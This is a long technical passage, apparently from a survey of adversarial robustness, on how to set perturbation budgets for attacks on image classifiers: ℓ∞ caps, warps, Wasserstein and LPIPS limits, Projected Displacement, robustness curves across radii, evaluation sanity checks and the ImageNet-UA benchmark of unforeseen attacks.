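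The cap has to be applied while the attack runs. When the researchers ran an uncapped attack on a small CIFAR-10 network and trimmed the result to 16/255 afterwards, it succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with 92.2% when they applied the cap throughout. For a second attack, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. Trimming afterwards removes part of the perturbation, and the attack can no longer compensate by changing the image elsewhere.

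The paper selects the tightest cap tested that keeps 95% of the attack's success. On ordinary networks, this cap ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. On a transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one attack needed the full uncapped range. The rule is a good way to learn how much an attack relies on large changes, but it can't set a budget because the selected cap depends on the attack and the network.

*Don't Waste the Noise*, also from October 2026, caps the change to any individual value at around 12/255, three times its limit on the average change. Its attack computes the gradient once on the clean image, then applies a reward for changing values where the gradient is large and a penalty for changing them elsewhere. On ten robust networks, this raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 points over the best comparison attack under the same limits. Against the CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues,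 the success rate rose from 10.3% to 18.0%.

The perturbations also became more distorted according to perceptual measures, although they used no more of the average budget. An existing ℓ1 attack adapted to these limits was even stronger. There is therefore more reason to doubt robust accuracy under a new combined budget than at 8/255, where researchers have had years to improve the attacks.

### Shifts, rotations and warps

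Shifting a photograph by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but a shift, like cropping, can exceed any small norm budget. A budget for such changes can instead limit the transformation itself. For a rotation combined with a shift, it can limit the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances. In their 2017 study of these attacks, Engstrom and colleagues allowed CIFAR-10 images to rotate by up to 30 degrees and shift by up to about 3 pixels.

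An attacker can search a limited set of shifts and rotations without gradients. Shifts of up to 3 whole pixels in each direction give 49 positions, and rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps give 61 angles, so trying every combination takes 2,989 images. The limits are also easy to judge by looking at a picture turned by 30 degrees. They still depend on the task, because turning a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, while a photograph of a cat shows a cat at any angle.

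Warps give the attacker more freedom. In StAdv, an attack Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, each pixel gets its own small displacement, and a penalty discourages neighbouring pixels from moving in different directions. The researcher has to choose how smooth the warp must be as well as how far pixels may move, because moving every pixel a small distance to the left leaves the picture looking the same, but moving neighbouring pixels the same distance in opposite directions makes its edges ragged.

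### The cost of moving brightness

Wasserstein distance measures the difference between two images by how much brightness has to move between pixels, and how far, to turn one into the other. Each movement counts as the amount of brightness times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. If an image's total brightness is 1, moving a tenth of it by one pixel counts as 0.1, and so does moving a twentieth of it by two pixels. Small shifts and rotations produce small Wasserstein distances, while scattered noise can produce a large one because brightness has to travel to each noisy pixel. The basic definition covers only images with equal total brightness, so it can't measure a slight brightening of the whole picture.

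Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed the Wasserstein ball as a budget for adversarial examples in 2019. Finding the nearest image inside the ball requires solving a transport problem at every step of the attack, so they used a fast approximation called Sinkhorn iteration. At a radius of 0.1, their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3% accuracy, and adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%.

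The approximation had made the attack much too weak. In 2020 Wu and colleagues computed the projection exactly and also tried the Frank–Wolfe method, which avoids projection. They cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, where the earlier attack had left it at 65.6%. Anyone using the earlier attack to find the radius at which networks begin to fail would have overestimated it by a large factor. The same caution applies to the 76% from adversarial training.

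The German organisation appliedAI later compared the Frank–Wolfe attack with another improved version, by Hu and colleagues, on ten ImageNet classes. Frank–Wolfe fooled the network more often but took 902 seconds per batch of 64 images, compared with 329 seconds for the other attack. At larger budgets, some images from the faster attack were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while others had very noticeable perturbations. A single Wasserstein radius, like a single ℓ∞ radius, therefore doesn't determine whether a viewer would notice the change, even when it can be described as simply as "a tenth of the brightness by one pixel".

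### Limits on LPIPS distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define the budget itself, in place of a norm. They computed the distance from a network's activations, the numbers it produces internally on the way to its answer:

1. Run both images through a fixed network and record the activations at each layer.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of activations to length 1.
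3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the results into one long list, φ, and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

The perturbation set then contains every δ with

$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose a layer has two activations at some position, (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the attacked one. After rescaling, the pairs are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the attack had instead doubled the original activations to (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because it depends only on their proportions.

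Laidlaw and colleagues left out the usual weights fitted to human judgements and took the square root of the final sum, so a limit of 0.5 on their scale cannot be compared with the LPIPS scores that Khanmohammadi and colleagues reported.

#### Keeping an attack within the limit

With a pixel norm, an attack can bring an image back into the ball by clipping or shrinking the perturbation. An LPIPS ball has an irregular shape that depends on the network, so Laidlaw and colleagues designed two approximate attacks. The first, Perceptual PGD, treats the loss and the activations as linear near the current image. It solves for the step that raises the loss most for a given change in activations, then moves the image back if it has left the ball.

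The second, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

$$\text{loss} - \lambda \max(0,\; d - \varepsilon)$$

where d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. The program adjusts λ until the attack stays within the limit. For training, they used a quicker version that keeps λ on a fixed schedule and may end slightly outside the ball. A small overshoot does little harm in training, but it would invalidate a test.

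#### The human study

To compare the measure with human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues recruited viewers online and showed them a photograph from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a tenth of its classes, and an attacked version of it, in either order. Each picture appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. Viewers then said whether the two were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which they had made using seven attacks at three strengths each. When the pictures were identical, viewers called them different only 4.1% of the time.

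Across the seven kinds of attack, the correlation between the average LPIPS distance and the share of "different" answers was 0.94. This strongly supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, since the seven included ℓ∞ noise, warps and recolouring. ℓ2 distance agreed with viewers less well than features from an untrained network did.

The correlation is less useful for setting a limit on individual images. It compares averages over many pairs, which hide the differences Eddoubi and colleagues found between images at a fixed ℓ∞ radius. Each attack also appeared in weak, medium and strong versions, and any measure that grows with attack strength would show some correlation for that reason alone.

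#### Results on CIFAR-10

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains with the quick LPIPS attack instead of ordinary PGD. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 in the last two columns.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | Warps | Perceptual PGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
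| Adversarial, warps | 86.2 | 0.1 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAT, distance from the network in training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 26.6 | 9.8 |

Training on 8/255 perturbations gave almost no protection against warps, and training on warps gave none against 8/255 perturbations. PAT protected against both without training on either. With distances from AlexNet, it resisted warps better than the network trained on them. On ImageNet-100, the best PAT network withstood all of five other attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. These gains show that an LPIPS budget covers a wider variety of changes than a norm ball does.

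The tradeoff on CIFAR-10 was a loss of about 20 points of accuracy at 8/255 and up to 15 points on clean images. PAT with AlexNet distances has an advantage in the last two columns because the tests also used AlexNet to measure the perturbation limit.

LPA still defeated that network on more than 90% of images. This could mean that training failed or that a limit of 0.5 is too large, depending on what CIFAR-10 images look like at that distance. Laidlaw and colleagues used the study to choose limits for ImageNet-100 that were about equally noticeable across attacks. The study used no CIFAR-10 images, so it cannot show that a change of 0.5 to those images goes unnoticed or preserves their class.

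### Learning the set from pairs, or asking judges

Instead of a general measure of similarity, a researcher can learn one particular kind of change from examples. Wong and Kolter proposed this in 2020. The training data are pairs, such as the same scene under two different lights. A generator g learns to produce the second picture from the first and a short list of numbers z, and the perturbation set is

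$$\{\, g(x,z) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The attacker runs ordinary PGD on z instead of the pixels, and can easily stay within the limit by shrinking z whenever it grows too long. Wong and Kolter applied the method to corrupted CIFAR-10 images and to changes in lighting, and trained networks that were more robust to both.

The radius limits z, so its value has no meaning outside that generator. A researcher can choose it by finding how large the norm of z must be to reproduce pairs held back from training. This ties the budget to changes that really occur, which suits a test of reliability. However, a rare change missing from the pairs will probably be missing from the set, and a poor generator may add pictures that no camera would produce.

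Human judges can replace the radius altogether. Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest that works this way in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Defenders submit a classifier that separates birds from bicycles and may decline to answer when it is unsure. Attackers can submit any picture, and they win if the classifier confidently mislabels one that people find unambiguous. They can change a photograph completely or take a new one, as in the scenarios that Gilmer and colleagues considered realistic.

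Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this freedom with their own perceptual budget. A conspicuous sticker on a bicycle breaks a limit on visible change, but the contest allows it as long as people still see a bicycle. The organisers must decide how many judges have to agree and what counts as a confident answer, and these rules act much like a threshold. Judges are also too slow to check every step of an attack or every training image, so a defender needs another measure for training. The contest's great advantage is that nobody can win with an image whose true label has changed, as happened with 727 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

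### Projected Displacement

A perturbation that pushes an image towards another class is more likely to change the image's true label than one of the same length in another direction. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) based a measure called Projected Displacement (PD) on this idea in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label.

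Let u be an unsafe direction of length 1 and g(x, u) the distance from image x to the class boundary along u. The threat of a perturbation δ is

$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in the direction u. The threat is the largest fraction of the way to a boundary that δ covers in any unsafe direction.

Suppose an image has two pixel values and one unsafe direction, (1, 0), with the boundary 4 units away. The perturbation (3, 0) moves the image 3 units towards the boundary, so its threat is 3/4 = 0.75. The perturbation (0, 3) has the same ℓ2 length but doesn't move the image towards the boundary, so its threat is 0. The perturbation (−3, 0) also has a threat of 0 because it points away from the boundary. The perturbation (3, 3) is longer than the others but has the same threat as (3, 0), 0.75.

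#### Why the limit is 1

PD has a natural threshold of 1. If x + δ belongs to another class, δ points in an unsafe direction and goes past the boundary in that direction, so its threat is above 1. The true label therefore cannot change while the threat is at most 1, and the perfect classifier has perfect robust accuracy at this threshold. With a norm, a single radius guarantees this only if it is small enough for the most vulnerable image.

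The limit can still exclude harmless changes. Suppose the other class occupies only a small region around (5, 0), with its near edge at (4, 0). The perturbation (5, 5) misses the region, but it moves 5 units in the direction (1, 0), so its threat is at least 1.25.

#### Estimating the boundaries from training images

Computing the exact threat requires the true class boundaries, and anyone who knew those would already have a perfect classifier. (The lemma of Tramèr and colleagues on aligned distances leads to the same difficulty.) Muthukumar and colleagues therefore estimate the boundaries from training images:

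1. From each class, pick one image at random, then repeatedly add the image least similar to those already picked, until there are 50.
2. For an image x, treat the direction from x to each picked image of another class as unsafe.
3. Assume that the boundary lies halfway to the picked image.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each image gets 49,950 unsafe directions. Storing the picked images takes about 7.5 billion numbers. Assuming that the boundary lies halfway to the picked image is a heuristic. If it were placed at the picked image instead, a perturbation could move an image almost all the way to a photograph of another class and still score below 1.

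Keeping an attack within the limit is easy because each unsafe direction rules out everything beyond a flat surface. In the two-value example, a limit of 0.5 lets δ go at most 2 units in the direction (1, 0). Scaling an attack at (3, 3) down to (2, 2) brings it back within the limit and takes one division. Moving it to the nearest allowed point, (2, 3), also works, but with thousands of directions, finding the nearest point takes repeated corrections. LPIPS and other learned distances have no projection this simple.

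PD can also use extra information about the task. One version counts only the pixels inside an outline of the object. In an example from the paper, this lowers the threat of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raises the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another version raises the threat of movement towards a closely related class.

#### The comparison with DreamSim

DreamSim is a distance learned from a large set of human similarity judgements. Muthukumar and colleagues compared it with PD on ImageNet, using blur, noise, fog, compression and other common corruptions at five levels of severity, each applied to 5,000 photographs. They assumed that these corruptions preserve the class. For changes that alter the class, they used the difference between two photographs from different classes.

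A good measure should give the corruptions low scores and the swaps between classes high ones. PD and DreamSim both did so for most corruptions, while ℓ∞ gave many harmless corruptions scores as high as those of the swaps. The table shows some scores for one photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at the highest of the five levels. The bottom row gives the researchers' thresholds, set at about half the average score of a swap.

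| Change | ℓ∞ | PD | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Swap to another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

PD accepts the noise but rejects the brighter picture, while DreamSim does the opposite. Both reject fog and snow. Muthukumar and colleagues explain that severe weather effects remove most of the picture's content. This explanation is reasonable, but it contradicts the assumption that these corruptions are safe. Only a test with viewers could show which scores are right.

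PD did about as well as DreamSim without using human judgements or a pretrained network, which matters for tasks such as medical imaging, where similarity data are hard to get. But the test was easy, because a swap replaces the entire photograph, whereas an attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the class.

#### Small changes of class that PD misses

PD as computed from training images probably allows many small perturbations that change the class. The assumed boundary lies halfway to a picked image, and a perturbation δ cannot move an image further in any direction than the length of δ. The threat is therefore at most 1 whenever δ is no longer than half the distance to the nearest picked image of another class, even if δ changes the class.

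Gaziv and colleagues estimated that two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance. At that distance, the perturbation of length 19 that replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple has a threat of at most 0.29, and the perturbations of length 30 that led people to see a chosen new animal about 60% of the time have a threat of at most 0.46. PD would reject the first only if a picked image lay within 38 of the goldfinch, and the others only if one lay within 60 of the animal photographs.

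CIFAR-10 has the same problem at 8/255. Dai and colleagues found no unavoidable error at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, so no two images of different classes were within 4.0 of each other. The assumed boundaries are therefore at least 2.0 away. A perturbation within 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, so its threat is at most 0.87. If test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another, a PD limit of 1 allows every perturbation in the 8/255 budget, including those that ruined hundreds of images for Bartoldson and colleagues' raters.

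The cause is the same gap in the data that makes distances between classes unreliable. The result also depends on which images the program picks. An image of an unusual pose may be the only example of a direction that matters, and one mislabelled photograph can make a safe direction look unsafe.

#### Robust accuracy with PD

Muthukumar and colleagues tested six robust ImageNet networks by combining PD with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Adding PD raised robust accuracy by 7 to 13 points, from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for the one that was weakest under ℓ∞ alone. They take the improvement as a sign that PD removes unsafe perturbations.

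Two details of the test weaken this reading. The combined budget uses the same number for both limits, so the PD limit was also 16/255, or about 0.063, rather than 1, the value the theory supports. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 24.3, so a PD limit of 1 would seldom have excluded anything.

Muthukumar and colleagues also ran AutoAttack under the ℓ∞ limit alone, then moved the finished perturbation into the PD set. The same shortcut lowered the success rates of the capped ℓ1 attacks by 45 and 88 points. They acknowledge that an attack adapted to PD would often give lower robust accuracy, so part or all of the gain may come from a weakened attack.

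### Distances that an attack can distort

An attack aimed only at a classifier may also disturb a learned distance, as Sen and colleagues saw with the features of Inception V3. appliedAI tested whether LPIPS has this problem by attacking the image classifier VGG-16. They added each perturbation to the image it was made for and also to other images, where it looked similar but rarely caused a mistake. With an ℓ∞ attack at 0.05, VGG-16 misclassified 99% of the images that had their own perturbation and 7% of those that had another image's.

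LPIPS gave the real attacks clearly higher distances than the transplanted ones when it used VGG-16 itself, but almost the same distances when it used AlexNet. This supports measuring the budget with a different network from the one under attack, at least for ℓ∞ attacks. Wasserstein attacks also changed the scores when LPIPS used other networks, and appliedAI concluded that comparing Wasserstein and norm-based attacks fairly still requires human surveys.

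The evidence on Wasserstein attacks is weaker than the evidence on VGG-16. These attacks move brightness around within a picture, so their perturbations follow its edges. The same perturbation won't follow the edges of another picture and may actually look worse there, in which case a difference in LPIPS would be correct.

The LPIPS attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues are a harder test because they search directly for adversarial images within the LPIPS limit. LPIPS still matched viewers' average answers well when the study included these images. That result doesn't rule out an attacker deliberately creating images for which LPIPS is a poor measure of visible change. One proposed defence, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformations to both pictures and averages the distances, so a perturbation has to distort the distance under many transformations at once.

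PD has no trained network to fool, but an attacker who knows which training images it uses can look for a change to the image that alters its class and points away from all of those training images.

### Comparing results under different measures

The network trained at 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 table scores 20 points higher than the AlexNet version of PAT against attacks at 8/255 but 60 points lower against warps, so neither is more robust in general. PAT is the better choice for a defender who knows that attackers can warp images but cannot add noise, and the other network is better if they can only add noise.

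Limits under different measures are no easier to compare than radii in different norms. For example, a PD limit of 0.5 means halfway to an estimated class boundary, which has no equivalent in LPIPS or ℓ∞. A lower success rate under a new measure may therefore only reflect a tighter limit.

Human judgements can put the limits on a common scale. Laidlaw and colleagues matched their ImageNet-100 limits by how often people noticed a difference, which suits a budget for hidden attacks. A budget that has to preserve the true label would instead call for matching limits by how often the strongest attacks change the class that people see. Neither study provides that comparison, because Laidlaw and colleagues asked viewers only whether two pictures were the same, and Muthukumar and colleagues had no viewers.

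## Testing and reporting across many radii

A researcher who has chosen a measure of change but has no good reason to prefer one radius can test the model over a range of radii and publish all the results. Few did so in the field's early years. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single radius, and only five examined a wide range.

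### The robustness curve

A robustness curve plots a model's error against the radius. For a distance d and a classifier f, Risse and colleagues define it as

$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\big)$$

R(ε) is the share of images that the model gets wrong under some perturbation of size at most ε, so R(0) is the error on clean images. Many papers instead plot robust accuracy, 1 − R(ε), which never rises as ε grows.

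The invented accuracies below, in per cent, show why the whole curve matters.

| Radius | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80 | 74 |
| 4/255 | 72 | 69 |
| 8/255 | 50 | 56 |
| 16/255 | 12 | 25 |

Model A is better at 2/255 and 4/255, and model B is better at 8/255 and 16/255. Linear interpolation between 4/255 and 8/255 puts the crossover at about 5.3/255. A researcher who tested only at 4/255 would recommend A, and one who tested only at 8/255 would recommend B.

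A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one pass, because it returns the smallest successful perturbation it can find for each image. Suppose a model misclassifies one of ten clean images, and the attack finds distances of 1.5, 3, 3.5, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 20 steps of 1/255 for the other nine. Eight images have distances above 2 steps, so accuracy at 2/255 is 80%. By the same count, accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255.

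A fixed-budget attack such as PGD takes more work because it must be run several times on each image. Dong and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds on each image. Narrowing a range of 32 steps to half a step takes six runs. With either method, a better attack might find smaller perturbations, so the true accuracy curve may lie below the published one.

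### Where real curves cross

Risse and colleagues used PGD to test small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, converted from their error rates.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter) | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on small margins | 58 | 37 | 16 |
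| Penalty on small ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Risse and colleagues consider all three radii reasonable, because papers typically test CIFAR-10 networks at 10/255 or below.

They also prove that curves can cross any number of times. Their construction places all the data on a line and uses two classifiers that are both perfect on clean data. In a small version, the first classifier has its boundary at −10 and the second at 10. Two points from the lower class lie at −11 and −14, and two from the upper class lie at 12 and 13. At small radii, the first classifier can fail only on the lower points, which are 1 and 4 away from its boundary, and the second can fail only on the upper points, which are 2 and 3 away from its boundary. The second classifier is therefore more robust at a radius of 1.5, and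 the first at 3.5. Adding points at suitable distances produces any number of further crossings, so testing at a few more radii cannot guarantee that the ranking holds between them.

Changing the training radius can also make curves cross, as with the networks that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 and 16/255. But a crossing matters only if it falls within a range of radii that somebody cares about. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). At 25/255, the attacks by Sharif and colleagues already left many images hard to recognise, so the lower accuracy of TRADES at 38/255 is a weak reason to avoid the method.

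The useful range also differs between datasets. Among 10,000 German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found two images of different classes only 0.07 apart in ℓ∞, or about 18/255. If classes must be at least two radii apart, the largest usable radius for traffic signs is about 9/255, barely above the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Each curve also applies to only one norm, and classifiers may rank differently in another. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, or by their Euclidean length for ℓ2. Suppose one classifier has weights (3, 4) and gives an image a score of 35. Its distances are 35/7 = 5 in ℓ∞ and 35/5 = 7 in ℓ2. A second classifier with weights (5, 0) and a score of 30 has a distance of 6 in both norms, so it is more robust than the first in ℓ∞ but less robust in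 ℓ2.

### Summarising a curve in one number

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the area under the accuracy curve, which is the average accuracy over all radii up to a limit:

$$\text{AUAC} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

The average still depends on the upper limit of the range, and changing that limit can reverse the ranking of two models. Between 2/255 and 8/255, model A from the invented example averages 66.0% and model B 65.5%. If the range extends to 16/255, A averages 46.0% and B 51.2%.

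The same thing happened when Bouniot and colleagues trained their defence with different settings of one parameter. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a setting of 10 had the highest area up to 16/255 (44.69%, compared with 44.26% for a setting of 1). Up to 30/255, the setting of 1 had a higher area than the setting of 10 (29.69%, compared with 28.09%). On CIFAR-100, the curves for settings of 1 and 100 crossed near 5/255.

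They chose 16/255 because they considered larger perturbations visible, and 30/255 because they thought people would no longer recognise the class beyond it. They based both limits on example images, and both seem high, since raters could no longer see the original class in hundreds of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. An average over radii up to 30/255 gives nearly three quarters of its weight to radii above 8/255.

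The average makes more sense as a way of handling uncertainty about the attacker's limit than as a description of one attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who may use any perturbation up to 16/255 gains nothing by staying below 8/255. The weights should then reflect how likely each limit is, and equal weights for every radius up to 30/255 would need to be justified.

The median smallest perturbation needs no upper limit, but it depends on a single point of the curve, the radius at which accuracy falls to 50%. That radius is 8/255 for model A and about 9.5/255 for model B, so the median favours B and does not show A's lead at small radii.

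### Checks that expose a faulty evaluation

A curve across many radii can reveal mistakes that a score at one radius would hide. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects checks from cases where published defences later failed, and two of them concern the shape of this curve.

- Accuracy should never rise with the radius. A larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one, so an attack that does worse with more freedom has gone wrong. (The rise in the paper-ballot study came after printing and scanning, which the attack had not taken into account.)
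- Accuracy should reach zero when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker can then replace the image with one from another class. Even before that, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

The second check has an exception for models that give every image the same label, much like the one Ding and colleagues trained at 24/255. Such a model keeps about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 however large the budget is. A flat curve therefore suggests a broken attack if accuracy stays at 40%, but a useless model if it stays near 10%.

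Other checks compare attacks. An attack with many small steps should beat one with a single step, and an attack that uses the model's gradients should beat one that doesn't. If a gradient-free attack does better, the defence is probably masking the gradients. This means that damaging perturbations still exist, but the gradients no longer point towards them.

The table gives an example from the 2019 results of Dong and colleagues. It lists accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent, under a gradient-based attack (the iterative fast gradient sign method) and two attacks that only query the model for its output probabilities.

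| Defence | Gradient-based | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.3 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 12.2 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Random noise inside the network | 23.5 | 79.7 | 48.6 |

For adversarial training, the gradient-based attack and NATTACK give similar results. The ensemble fails the check because NATTACK reduced its accuracy to 2.4%, while the gradient-based attack reduced it only to 12.2%. For the randomised network, NES alone would have given an accuracy of 79.7%, more than three times the figure under the gradient-based attack. Random outputs make NES's gradient estimates unreliable. A complete, smooth robustness curve from NES would have been just as misleading as the single score.

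Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. They write that gradient-based attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, while gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries. Running the attack from at least ten random points inside the ball guards against a poor starting point.

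Results from several attacks have to be combined image by image. If two attacks each leave a model with 60% accuracy but fool it on entirely different images, the model withstands both on only 20% of images, whereas reporting the lower of the two accuracies would give 60%.

An evaluation can pass all these checks and still be unsound. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their list, and they put more weight on designing an attack for the particular defence. The curve also has sampling error. With the 1,000 ImageNet images that Dong and colleagues used, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so two curves one point apart are not clearly different.

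### Choosing a radius by how often attacks succeed

Some researchers fix the attack's success rate and work back to the radius. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, did this for six datasets of tables and measurements, such as credit records. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its values, and a random forest combines the votes of many trees. They define the success rate as

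$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack at } \varepsilon}{\text{accuracy without an attack}}$$

and look for the radius at which it equals 10%:

1. Train an ordinary random forest, with no defence.
2. Guess a radius, and use an exact solver to find which test inputs have a successful perturbation of that size.
3. Compute the success rate and use it to make a better guess.
4. Repeat until the rate is close to 10%, storing the smallest successful perturbation found for each input to save work.

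They use an undefended forest because training a defended one would already depend on the radius they are trying to find. They keep the target low because detectors are likely to flag large perturbations. All the defences then face the same radius on a given dataset, which makes them comparable.

The resulting radius depends on the forest. Deeper trees tended to give smaller radii on the larger or more complex datasets. The number of trees had little effect once there were enough, and using a tenth of the trees cut the solver's time by a factor of ten to over a thousand. The method therefore needs little compute, but the user still has to choose the depth.

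For CIFAR-10 images, the choice of model would matter even more. For the ordinary network that Dong and colleagues tested, the median smallest perturbation that fooled it was about half a colour step, so attacks succeed on 10% of images at an even smaller radius. The network that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 had 85.1% accuracy on clean images and 67.7% at 4/255. Linear interpolation between these figures suggests that attacks succeed on 10% of images at about 2/255. At the usual 8/255, attacks have a success rate of 45% on this network and 100% on an ordinary one.

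A radius chosen this way is useful for comparing models because it avoids sizes at which they all succeed or all fail. But it doesn't reflect what attackers do or what people see. If someone invents a better defence and recalibrates the radius on it, the radius grows even though the images and the attackers are the same.

### Attacks that the defender did not train against

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for "unforeseen" attacks, which the defender must not use in training. It began with six attacks: ℓ1 changes, warps, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow, and Gabor noise (a patterned texture). The fog and snow attacks adjust the fog or snowflakes to mislead the classifier as much as possible.

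Fog density and warp size have no common unit, so "Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" calibrates each attack by the accuracy of networks adversarially trained against it. The range starts at the largest strength at which such a network is still about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images. It ends where accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. The paper uses six strengths in this range, chosen so that adversarially trained networks have about the same accuracies as they do against ℓ∞ attacks.

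A model's score for an attack is its total accuracy over the six strengths, as a percentage of the total for the best adversarially trained networks. If the totals are 210 and 350, the score is 60. Testing at several strengths matters because a network trained on ℓ2 perturbations looked robust to weak warps but was not robust to stronger ones.

The table shows networks trained at different ℓ∞ radii on 100 ImageNet classes.

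| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the training radius grows from 8/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rises while the score against unforeseen attacks falls. A team that wanted general robustness but looked only at ℓ∞ results would therefore train at too large a radius. The best network trained on ℓ2 perturbations reached a mean score of 50.7.

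Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the benchmark in a later version of the paper. The expanded benchmark has eight core attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation, each at three strengths. The main score is the average accuracy at the middle strength. They also ran a study with human viewers at that strength to check that the pictures keep their meaning. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the full ImageNet task.

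| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | Average, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained at ℓ2 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 (large) | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

The large ordinary ConvNeXt network has no robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, yet on other image changes it nearly matches a smaller network trained to be robust at that radius. The networks differ in size and training data as well as in their defences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defences. It still shows that a network can score zero inside a small ℓ∞ ball without scoring near zero on other changes.

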